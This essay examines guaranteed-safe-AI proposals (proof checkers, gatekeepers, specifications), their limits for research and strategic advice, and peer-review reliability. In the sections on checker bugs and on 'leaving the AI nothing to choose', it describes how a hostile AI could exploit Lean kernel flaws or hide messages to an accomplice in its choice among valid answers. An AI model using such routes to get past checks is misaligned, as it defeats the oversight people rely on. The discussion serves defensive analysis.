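# Research judgment, problem selection and strategic advice as work that proofs cannot certify

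## What a proof certifies and what it takes for granted

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping advanced AI systems under control using mathematical proof. In the strictest version, an AI system may affect the world only through outputs that come with a proof, which a small program checks before the output is released. The proof shows that the output meets a requirement that people wrote beforehand, so they can use the output without trusting the system that produced it. Supporters mostly have software, hardware and infrastructure in mind. Critics reply that much of the work people most want from a very capable AI, such as choosing research problems, reading ambiguous evidence or advising governments, has no such written requirement.

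### Statements, proofs and checkers

In everyday mathematics, a proof is prose that convinces other mathematicians. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, describe a wide gap between this practice and the theoretical definition of a proof. By that definition, a proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The chain starts from axioms, statements that everyone using the system accepts without proof, and from definitions, which fix the meaning of new terms using old ones. It ends in a formal statement, a sentence in a language so exact that a machine can read it in only one way.

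A small example is the proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Let S stand for "the next number after", so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Then

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4.

Each equality applies one rule or definition. A computer can check them all, and so could someone with no idea what numbers are for.

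A proof assistant is software that does this checking. The best known is Lean, created by Leonardo de Moura, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Writing out every step by hand is tedious, so Lean comes with tactics, programs that search for steps and fill them in. Errors in a tactic do no harm, because the kernel, a much smaller program, checks each step the tactic produces. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course book, describes the same division of work in a similar system.

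Lean's logic has three standard axioms. One of them treats two statements that imply each other as equal. An author can add more axioms, but a proof that uses them establishes its theorem only if they hold. Somebody who adds the desired conclusion as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on.

### The sorting example

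Proofs about computer programs work the same way. Suppose a programmer wants a function, sort, that puts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. She writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the output must satisfy:

For every list L, sort(L) is sorted.

A specification for a sorting program might require only that no element of the output be larger than the one after it. An AI system sends back a program with a proof that it meets this specification. Lean accepts the proof, which is correct, but the program is useless because it ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The empty list meets the specification because it has no elements.

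The programmer had written down half of what she wanted. The output must also contain each number exactly as often as the input does. If she required only that every number in one list occur somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both conditions in place, each list has only one correct output, and the proof shows that the program produces it, but not how quickly. A program that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one would also meet both conditions, and twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion orderings.

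*who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents autonomously built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. Testing then found two bugs. One was a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker crash or stall a program, in a part that nobody had written a specification for. The other was in the C++ code that runs compiled Lean programs, and the proofs relied on that code being correct.

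### World model, specification, verifier and gatekeeper

A sorting program needs no knowledge of the world. An AI system that runs a machine or designs a molecule has effects outside the computer, and a requirement about those effects needs a mathematical account of how they come about. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore build their framework from three parts:

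- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a guarantee that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model.

Ideally, the guarantee is a machine-checkable proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. They grade world models from having no model, through trained black-box simulators, to models that provably follow from the laws of physics. The specifications they consider range from the verdict of a panel of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want in any situation.

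Their worked examples differ widely on these scales. For translating a program from C into Rust, the specification is that both programs behave alike and that the new one lacks certain classes of security hole, which computer scientists know how to write formally. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body, but both are still descriptions in English.

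In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) place the check at the point where an output becomes an action. They propose "provable contracts", rules built into secure hardware that let a DNA synthesizer or a drone run only if it receives a valid proof that the action complies. A checking system in this position is now commonly called a gatekeeper. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024) used the word when it launched its Safeguarded AI programme, but meant a gatekeeper that is itself an AI.

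ARIA named the balancing of electricity grids as one application. A simplified example, with invented figures, shows how an output gets from request to release. A grid should keep its alternating current near 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power stations supply more than customers draw, and it falls when they supply less. Before any request arrives, engineers write down a world model and a specification. In the model, the frequency changes by 0.0005 hertz for every megawatt of mismatch, and demand in the coming hour is between 29,200 and 30,800 megawatts. The specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50. The model does not need to predict demand exactly, because the proof has to cover every value in the range.

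The operator now asks how much power to generate. The AI system submits a figure of 30,000 megawatts with a proof: demand differs from 30,000 by at most 800 megawatts, 800 × 0.0005 is 0.4, and 0.4 is less than 0.5. The gatekeeper checks each step against the model and the specification. It sends the figure to the power stations if every step holds and rejects it otherwise.

Dalrymple and colleagues would add two precautions after release. Software would keep comparing measurements from the grid with the model and hand control to a simpler, trustworthy backup if the two diverge. The permission can also expire, after an hour in this case, so that each proof covers only a short period.

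### Trusting the checker instead of the generator

The gatekeeper's verdict depends only on the statement and the proof, so a hostile AI, an honest engineer and a random-number generator would all get the same verdict on the same file. This is practical because proofs are hard to find and easy to check. As Tegmark and Omohundro explain, the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one may take more intelligence than any human has. Yet a checker for Metamath, another proof system, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write both the program and the proof, while humans control the specification and no AI may write the checker.

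Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof therefore has to trust the checker, and in the summer of 2026 several people found flaws in Lean's. On 22 July Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the file exploited a missing check, which made it possible to prove any statement. The file also got past a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel bug an hour after they received a report of it. In September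 a flaw came to light outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this flaw led Lean's editor to put its marks of approval next to nonsense.

The case for checking proofs still stands. As *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* notes, the Collatz file needed two different bugs in two programs, and anyone who read it could see that it cheated. The same essay contains a wager that within a year such a fake will survive both human and AI review. But the claim that the generator's intentions make no difference needs qualifying, because a capable system that searches for proofs can also search for bugs in the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) says ordinary testing is a poor defence, because these bugs tend to come from errors the developer never thought of.

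The better defence is to use several checkers written by different people, which Lean's manual recommends for high-risk cases. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. In its strictest procedure, a person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in isolation, confirms that it proves that statement, and can run a second checker alongside the kernel.

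### Leaving the AI nothing to choose

A valid proof can still leave the AI system considerable freedom. In the grid example, every whole number of megawatts from 29,800 to 30,200 meets the specification, so there are 401 acceptable answers. Choosing one of them can convey log₂ 401, or about 8.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Over 24 hourly requests, that is roughly 208 bits, enough for 26 characters of text. A hostile system could use the figures to send a message to an accomplice, or to push the grid towards whichever acceptable state suited it, and all its proofs would still be valid.

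Some proponents therefore want a further proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The engineers might require the figure that minimizes the largest possible departure from 50 hertz, and only 30,000 does that. The AI system can then submit 30,000 or decline to answer, which leaves it at most one bit of choice per request. That limit holds only if the gatekeeper withholds the text of the proof, since the system could choose among many proofs of the same theorem, and also hides how long the system took to reply.

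The full sorting specification already has a unique answer for numbers, but not for customer records sorted by surname, because ten customers called Smith can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders. Anyone who wants a unique answer has to settle every such detail in advance. Where that is too much work, the same proponents would accept an upper limit on the number of bits.

### The right statement and a model that fits

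Even if the checkers have no bugs and the answer is unique, the certificate shows only that if the axioms hold and the world behaves as the model describes, the output meets the specification as written.

The specification may be the wrong one. If the operator had also let the AI system disconnect customers, the system could have kept the frequency steady by blacking out a city, which is the same kind of failure as the empty list. A powerful search makes such failures more likely because it finds outputs that no engineer would have thought to exclude. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the stand-in. They regard a rule like "never give harmful advice" as especially hard to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and the term "harm"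 is vague.

The model may be wrong too. If a storm pushes demand to 31,500 megawatts, the mismatch is 1,500 megawatts and the frequency moves by 0.75 hertz, but the proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a valid proof will meet its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand per hour, the guaranteed probability after 1,000 hours, about six weeks, is only 37 percent. Estimating ε also takes observation and judgment about the grid.

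They reply to critics that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down where regulators and the public can examine them. This is an advantage, though an explicit assumption can still be false. ARIA's programme has shifted its effort in the same direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, programme director Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. She expects that as proof search grows, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants tools that help people audit both.

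Even in pure mathematics, where there is no outside world to model, a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. This error is called misformalization, and Lean's manual lists it among the risks that remain after the strictest check. Anyone in doubt has to compare the statement, and every definition it depends on, with what the author meant, and a proof checker cannot do this for a reader who doesn't know what that was.

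## The claim that decisive advice has no specification to check

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that nobody can write a specification for the most important work, which is a more basic problem than a wrong specification that somebody could correct. They mean work with decisive value, or enough value to change how the arrival of very capable AI turns out. An AI system that told governments how to keep control of its successors would have decisive value, while one that made accounting software cheaper would be useful but not decisive.

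The complaint is easier to assess as a numbered argument:

1. A proof-only AI system releases an output only with a valid proof that the output meets a specification people wrote beforehand.
2. Nobody can write a specification that good advice on research or strategy would meet and bad advice would fail.
3. The outputs for which people can write specifications, such as programs and theorems, do not have decisive value, even in combination with ordinary human work.
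4. People have no other way of checking decisive advice from an AI system they do not trust that would make it safe to act on.

If the first three statements are true, a proof-only system cannot deliver decisive value. If the fourth is also true, no untrusted system can safely deliver it by other means either. The first is just what "proof-only" means, and even a proven limit on the probability of failure requires somebody to define failure. The other three are disputed claims about the world.

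### Yudkowsky's two positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He expects that once a few groups can build AI systems capable of killing everyone, many others will be able to within three months to two years. He thinks humanity can survive only if one of the first groups uses its system to stop the rest, which he calls a pivotal act. A pivotal act is a narrower idea than decisive value, which could also come from slower, more cooperative improvements.

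In a September 2021 debate about how dangerous different kinds of AI would be, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether an AI system could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if a pivotal act required only a machine-readable proof, he would turn to that line of research at once. He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a proof of the abc conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. Developers could then try to train a system that memorized a huge number of shallow proof patterns and searched very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He was not sure this would work, but nothing he believed about intelligence ruled it out.

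Ngo wanted to know how much of this carried over to science, and in particular to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Yudkowsky saw three differences:

- People have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a machine can check a theorem.
- Science requires hypotheses about the real world, so the system has to model that world.
- A scientist plans experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects.

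He agreed that a system that only analysed data from a particle collider, without having built or run the collider, would be meaningfully less dangerous. But he knew of no pivotal act it could perform.

Only the first difference concerns missing specifications. The other two concern how dangerous the mind doing the work is, and a gatekeeper is supposed to contain that danger whatever its source.

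Yudkowsky takes his other position in the thirtieth item of a list of dangers that MIRI published in 2022, where he denies that there is any pivotal output people could check and then safely use. People would need the AI system only for a plan they could not have devised themselves, and such a plan relies on facts they don't know, so they cannot work out what it will do. In a later item, he compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they have never heard of.

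The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns what Yudkowsky would do if a world-saving theorem existed and the second is a reason to doubt that people could check anything so powerful. But the second shows less than it seems to, because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. A proof assistant could check a proof of the abc conjecture even if it contained ideas that no person has ever had.

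The air conditioner is different because its effects depend on physics that the man from the thirteenth century has no model of. MIRI's list makes this point in a separate item: the outputs of an advanced AI system pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their effects. So the question is whether people can write down a model and a requirement for anything decisive.

### How much of the world a specification can cover

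Steve Omohundro thought proofs could cover a great deal, and in an online discussion, also in September 2021, he put a fourteen-point case for them to Yudkowsky. He argued that existing logical systems can already express the laws of physics, computer hardware and programming languages. He added that AI systems were getting better at finding proofs, and that one could already prove 56 percent of the theorems in Metamath's library. He also argued that no concrete, well-specified and valuable ability required unsafe behaviour, giving as examples compiling programs, designing proteins and designing nanosystems, which are machines built at the scale of molecules.

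AI systems have become far better at proving theorems since then, but Yudkowsky's objection was about what to prove. He asked, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" He could not see how a theorem about the vast arrays of numbers inside a neural network would bear on whether the system would harm people. Omohundro answered that the proofs should constrain behaviour. To keep a robot butler at home, for example, engineers would represent the robot's position and the property boundary, as they more or less do already.

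This is a good answer for the butler, and gatekeepers rely on the same idea, but staying on the property is a condition on one measurable quantity. In the same exchange, Omohundro said he was still unsure how to constrain a system's use of language and did not want to count on encoding human values at that stage. Advice is language, and its quality depends partly on human values.

Tegmark and Omohundro later argued that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very probably find weaknesses and exploit them. If they are right, unproved strategic advice gives a hostile system an obvious way to do harm, and anyone who accepts their reasoning would have to do without such advice.

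The boldest claim made for the approach is that people can give any problem they want solved to an AI system that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs. People want to know how a government should respond to a rival's AI programme, but that problem does not come with a formal specification. Somebody could replace it with a formal question, but they would do most of the difficult thinking when choosing the replacement.

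Other supporters of guaranteed safe AI claim much less. They recommend it for well-understood domains that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They do not recommend it for chatbots, or where the result depends on particular people's decisions. Within these limits, a model can leave out a lot, provided it errs on the side of caution. To screen for dangerous viruses, for example, a system would not need to simulate a human body. It could compare each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any virus that might enter those cells. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which its designers could accept for the sake of safety.

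This kind of caution works for prohibitions but helps much less with advice, because an adviser who rejects every plan that might go wrong will have nothing to recommend, and doing nothing can be dangerous too. People ask for advice because they want to know which of several permissible plans is best.

Critics doubt that even the prohibitions will cover much. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this guaranteed only that the program was free of certain bugs, not that the rover would land safely. A buyer of a provably safe DNA synthesizer would still have to check that the machine matched the one in the proof. Critics also expect that AI systems able to supply the missing models of physics and biology will arrive too late to help. These are serious obstacles to guarantees about the physical world, but some critics assume that a model must be complete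 to be useful, and the virus example shows why that is wrong.

One critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such systems only where they could formally verify the answers. The question is fair, but the answer would not settle the argument, because verified systems might do half of the world's paid work without changing how the arrival of very capable AI turns out, or do one percent of it and change a great deal.

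### Uses for a proof-only AI

A single convincing example of a decisive use would refute the claim that checkable outputs are never enough. Several people have looked for one.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* outlines a three-stage plan. First, an AI system that answers only formally defined questions would earn its owners $100 billion or more in fields such as finance and materials science. The owners would then use the money to set up an intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research, and the system would help the agency break codes and find unknown software flaws. Finally, the agency would gain enough international authority to get such research banned.

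The search for software flaws is the easiest part of the plan to check, because a program has definite behaviour that a proof can describe. A proof about a new material holds only if the model of the chemistry is accurate, and it cannot show that anybody will buy the material. The last stage is persuasion and diplomacy, which by the essay's own account received much less thought. One commenter described the plan as really two plans, one to make a lot of money and another to save the world with it. The money might come more easily from a billionaire or a government, in which case the proofs would contribute little to the second plan.

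*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* is more ambitious. It lists twenty possible uses and assumes an oracle that accepts a problem stated about as precisely as one in a mathematics competition, translates it into a formal specification, proves the result and explains the proof. That assumes a lot, because the translation is one of the things in question. As a commenter pointed out, a theorem prover normally receives a statement that is already formal.

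Some entries have a clear formal statement. One is the Collatz conjecture, but it is listed only in the hope that a proof would bring new mathematics, some of which might help with alignment. Another is to find the trading rule that would have earned the most on past stock prices. A machine could check an answer, but the best rule might just be a record of which shares went up and when, which would be useless for future trading.

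The entry that would matter most is a solution to the alignment problem. The list's author defines an AI system as aligned if a simulation of all living people, given infinite time to study the world the system creates, would agree that it is aligned. One reader objected that human memory is finite. People with minds enlarged enough for the task might no longer share our values, so their approval might not show that the system is aligned with us. Nobody knows how to simulate even one person. Under pressure from commenters, the author estimated that only two or three of the list's twenty uses would be practical with the systems people will build before AI progress accelerates out of control.

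A third proposal tries to get ideas instead of plans. In *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, people give an AI system mathematical definitions, including definitions of how computer programs behave. The system then looks for short programs that solve a toy problem and that it can prove many short theorems about. Filters remove uninteresting results, such as theorems that also hold for trivial programs or that a copy of the system a tenth of the size could prove. People read the programs and theorems, hoping to learn how intelligence works, but nobody runs the programs because some might be dangerous.

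The proofs are real and the subject is relevant, but a proof guarantees only that its theorem is true. The filters are guesses about what makes a theorem worth reading. Readers have to decide what a theorem means for real AI systems and what to do about it, and the essay leaves that last step open.

One way to try to skip the reading is to ask for a theorem about alignment directly, such as "Given a correct description of what every action leads to and how good each result is, this program chooses the best action." A program that meets this specification is easy to describe. It looks at every action and picks the one with the highest score, and the proof takes a few lines. The main problem is that somebody must supply the description. That would require predicting the effects of each action on the world and judging how good they are, which is most of what people wanted the AI system to work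 out. The program would also be far too slow to use, but requiring it to be fast would not remove this problem.

Verified software is the most promising exception, since it needs little or no world model. Computer scientists have proved the correctness of an entire microkernel, seL4 (a microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system). An AI system trying to escape human control would probably have to break into computers, and so would anyone trying to steal an AI system. If proof-only systems could rewrite the software that runs power stations, laboratories and data centres so that whole classes of attack became impossible, they might well change how the arrival of very capable AI turns out, without any machine having to certify strategic advice. The claim that checkable outputs lack decisive value is therefore too strong. It is more defensible to say that they are unlikely to be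 enough by themselves, since a government would still have to decide what to do with its secure computers.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that people may not need a proof of good advice, because they can recognize it when they see it. He argued that in almost every field of practical research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. If alignment research is similar, people could ask an AI system for ideas they would never have had and keep the ones that hold up when checked.

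John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general rule. People tend to think of problems whose answers are easy to test, such as solving an equation or guessing a password. Computer scientists call a class of problems with easily checked solutions NP, and most of them believe that some problems in it are much harder to solve than to check. But this doesn't apply to problems outside the class. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

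A software buyer can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. The supplier then has to avoid programs whose behaviour nobody can establish. Gatekeepers apply the same rule, which works wherever the buyer can state the requirement. No such proof is available for strategic advice, so the reader has the harder task of judging whatever advice they receive.

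Christiano's generalization fits much of ordinary research. An engineer who could not have designed a better battery can still charge it and measure how long it lasts. But the experience Christiano appeals to mostly involves colleagues who were not trying to deceive their reviewers. MIRI points out in its list that nobody could fully vouch for a plan from an equally clever person who was trying to fool them, and a more capable AI system would be harder to catch. Experience with batteries is also a poor guide to work that cannot be tested quickly. Researchers have proposed aids for human judges, such as debates between AI systems, which may make advice easier to check but would not prove it correct. Nobody has proved that people can check decisive advice in general, or that they cannot.

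### Four reasons why a check is missing

"There is no specification" can mean several things that call for different remedies. Suppose a government has £100 million for research on controlling AI and asks an AI system how to divide it among forty proposals. A proof can show that the amounts add up to £100 million and that no project receives more than it requested. It is harder to establish that the division is good, for any of four reasons.

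**People disagree about the criterion.** One minister may want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, while another wants results that industry can use. Each could write a formula, and a proof could show that a division is the best one under either formula, but not which formula to use. More information about the projects might not help the ministers agree. The same problem applies to an entry in the proof-oracle list, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". One commenter considered it the only plausible item of the twenty, but warned that the formal versions of those words would probably be less satisfactory than people would like. Choosing a criterion requires negotiation, or a decision by somebody with the authority to make it.

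**The answer depends on facts that no model contains.** Suppose the ministers agree to maximize the chance that AI companies adopt at least one of the resulting methods. That chance depends on how talented the researchers are and what the companies will want, and nobody has a mathematical model of either that deserves much trust. Misinformation has the same problem. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it with a false account of where it came from, so checking only the photograph cannot settle whether it will mislead anyone. Better science can reduce this problem, and already has in fields such as electricity grid control.

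**The outcome comes too late.** In ten years anyone will be able to count the methods that companies adopted, but the government has to spend the money this year. A proof could replace the wait only if its model stayed reliable for ten years. Late results still help in judging advisers who make many similar recommendations, because they build up a record, but they don't help with a decision that people face only once. MIRI gives such cases great weight in its list, since a failed first attempt to control a sufficiently powerful AI system might leave nobody to learn from it.

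**The value lies in choosing which statement to prove.** Suppose that all forty projects are attempts to prove a theorem, and that every theorem has a flawless formal statement. A gatekeeper could check each proof, but it would pass a trivial result as readily as a profound one. The government would still have to decide which theorems were worth paying for. A commenter on the proof-oracle list similarly said that finding the right theorem would be the hard part of using theorems to profit from the stock market. Better proof search does not remove this difficulty. As proofs become easier to produce, people can prove more statements, and choosing among them matters more.

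## How research problems are chosen and how choices are judged

Few researchers are taught how to choose a problem, though they spend years learning how to solve one. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, writes that senior scientists expect beginners to learn this by watching their teachers. Beginners with no better guide may choose whatever will get them into a prestigious journal. A few scientists have written down how they choose, and their advice divides the choice into steps. A researcher collects candidate problems, estimates how much each would matter and how likely it is to work, weighs that against the time and resources it would take, and decides when to give up.

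### Collecting and narrowing candidates

The best-known advice comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Labs. *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, asks why so few scientists make significant contributions. One reason he gave was that most do not work on important problems. He estimated that great scientists keep 10 to 20 such problems in mind and drop everything else when they find an idea that bears on one of them.

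Newport points out in his notes *You and Your Research* that Hamming considered a problem important only if it had large consequences and there was a reasonable way to attack it. By that standard, time travel is not an important problem, because nobody knows where to start. Hamming based his advice on decades of watching successful colleagues. He did not count the people who worked on important problems and got nowhere, so a reader can't tell from his talk how often the advice works.

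Alon, a systems biologist, treats the two parts of Hamming's definition separately, placing each problem on a diagram with feasibility on one axis and interest on the other. BenchFly's *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, a reprint of his essay, recommends erasing any problem that another beats on both axes. The remaining problems form what economists call the Pareto front, where no problem beats another on both axes. Given the scores, a computer could do this erasing and prove that it made no mistake. Choosing among the remaining problems depends on how a person weighs the two axes, and a new graduate student may reasonably weigh them differently from a professor.

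Alon asks new members of his laboratory to spend three months reading, talking and planning before they commit to a problem. Projects that look like a few months' work typically take years, so he thinks the delay is worthwhile. Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, gives similar advice in a course that, according to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), he developed with his late mentor Christopher Walsh. In a podcast episode, Night Science's *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree*, he recommends exploring several ideas before becoming attached to any of them. He also wants researchers to decide early which features of a project are fixed and which can change. A team might commit to a disease, for example, but remain free to change the drug. Anthropic's *Scientific Problem Selection Skills* turns Fischbach and Walsh's published framework into instructions for an AI assistant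 that scientists can ask what to work on.

### Two projects compared

Suppose a funder is comparing two projects, with invented figures. Project A costs 2 units and has a 10 percent chance of producing a result worth 100. Project B costs 1.5 and has a 60 percent chance of producing a result worth 15. Neither removes the other from Alon's diagram, since A would be more valuable and B is more likely to succeed. One way to choose is to multiply the chance of success by the value of success, which gives the expected value, and divide by the cost:

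- Project A: 0.10 × 100 ÷ 2 = 5
- Project B: 0.60 × 15 ÷ 1.5 = 6

B scores higher. The two projects would tie if A's chance of success were 12 percent, and at 13 percent A would rank first with a score of 6.5.

A proof assistant could confirm this arithmetic. It could also check a proof that, with the other figures held constant, B is better whenever A's chance is below 12 percent. This would help the funder by narrowing the disagreement to whether A's chance is below 12 percent, but the proof would not show whether it is. The obvious evidence is how often similar projects have succeeded. Even if the funder had records of 100 similar projects and 10 had succeeded, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be 3 percentage points, as large as the difference between 10 and 13 percent. Someone would also have to decide which past projects were similar enough to count.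 The value of 100 is even harder to defend, because it is an estimate of the worth of a discovery that nobody has made.

The formula is also a choice. Dividing by cost makes sense for a funder with many projects to pay for. A laboratory with 2 units to spend and no other use for the money should compare the undivided expected values, which are 10 for A and 9 for B, and choose A.

Both calculations assume that a project runs to the end, but researchers can stop early. Suppose the first 0.5 of A's cost pays for a pilot study. Every project that would succeed passes the pilot, and two-thirds of the projects that would fail do not. Out of 100 projects like A, the 10 that would succeed all pass, along with 30 of the other 90. The funder pays 50 for the pilots and then 60 to finish the 40 projects that passed. For 110 units it gets 10 successes worth 1,000 in total, or about 9.1 per unit of cost,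 which is much better than B.

A project that passes the pilot has a 25 percent chance of success. The funder should weigh that chance against the remaining cost of 1.5, since the money for the pilot has already been spent. The 25 percent figure depends on a guess about how often a doomed project passes the pilot.

### Spreading effort across a field

A project may be worth somebody's time even if it is second-best for every laboratory. The philosopher Philip Kitcher published a model of this in 1990, in which a research community can attack a problem by several methods. Each method is more likely to work the more people use it, but each extra person adds less than the one before. The community wants to maximize the chance that at least one method works.

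Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten researchers can choose between two methods. If all ten use the first, it has a 70 percent chance of working. If seven use the first and three use the second, the first has a 65 percent chance and the second has a 30 percent chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is then 1 − (0.35 × 0.70), or 75.5 percent, so the community does better by splitting up. But if each researcher considers only which method is more likely to work, all ten will choose the first.

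Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can improve how researchers divide themselves among methods. If a successful team shares the credit equally, each of ten people on the first method can expect 7 percent of a prize. Anyone who switches to the second method will do better if it has more than a 7 percent chance of success with one person working on it. Researchers who want credit can therefore move to neglected methods without anybody planning it.

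To find the best split, somebody would need to know the chance of success for each number of researchers, and measuring this would require teams of different sizes to attempt the same problem many times. The model also shows a weakness in judging projects one at a time, since ten advisers who all recommend the single most promising method may leave a field worse off than ten who disagree.

### How well experts judge proposals

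Funders get their estimates from experts. If expert judgment were reliable, two experts who read the same proposal would usually give it similar scores.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, tested this by replicating the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States. They compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written comments on the same group of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality in either. The outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewer received an application than on the research it proposed.

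A much larger study found some agreement, though not a lot. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability by the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, as opposed to differences between reviewers or chance. For a single review, this share was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging helps: if one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

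kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

The funder with the lowest reliability, 0.18, would need 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. It used between four and five.

Finding better reviewers would probably not solve the problem of disagreement. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest arose from particular applications or had no identifiable source. Specialists whom funders picked for their topic knowledge disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15 percent of the average level of disagreement, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The researchers recommend clearer criteria but expect only small gains from them.

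Some of this disagreement may be healthy, since reviewers with different expertise notice different things, and a panel that agrees completely may share a blind spot. But reviewers disagree most about whether to fund the strongest applications, which is where funders most need help. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application scored well enough to deserve money for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. The scores differed more among the poor applications, but a funder will reject a proposal whether it is rated "fair" or "deficient".

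*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three to a proposal, who assessed applications to a European Union research scheme. They agreed even before they met to discuss their marks. The study used a different review procedure and different statistics, so its results are hard to compare with those from Norway or the NIH, but they are a reason not to assume that every panel is as inconsistent as the one Pier and colleagues set up.

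Agreement among reviewers would matter less if their scores predicted which projects turn out well. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported in 2015 that NIH grants with better scores went on to produce more publications and citations. The title of a later analysis states its conclusion: *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. Both could be right if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones over a wide range but cannot rank those close to the funding line. Neither kind of study can show what the rejected projects would have achieved.

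Conference reviewers have an easier task, because they read finished papers and can see the results. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9 percent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, in which the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0 percent. They accepted 22.7 percent of papers on average, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 percent. The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

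They agreed least about the best work. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, and about a third of the time they disagreed about which was better. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses records from another conference, ICLR, for 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often two committees would disagree. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers per paper, matches the figure from the NeurIPS experiment.

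### Ideas from AI systems

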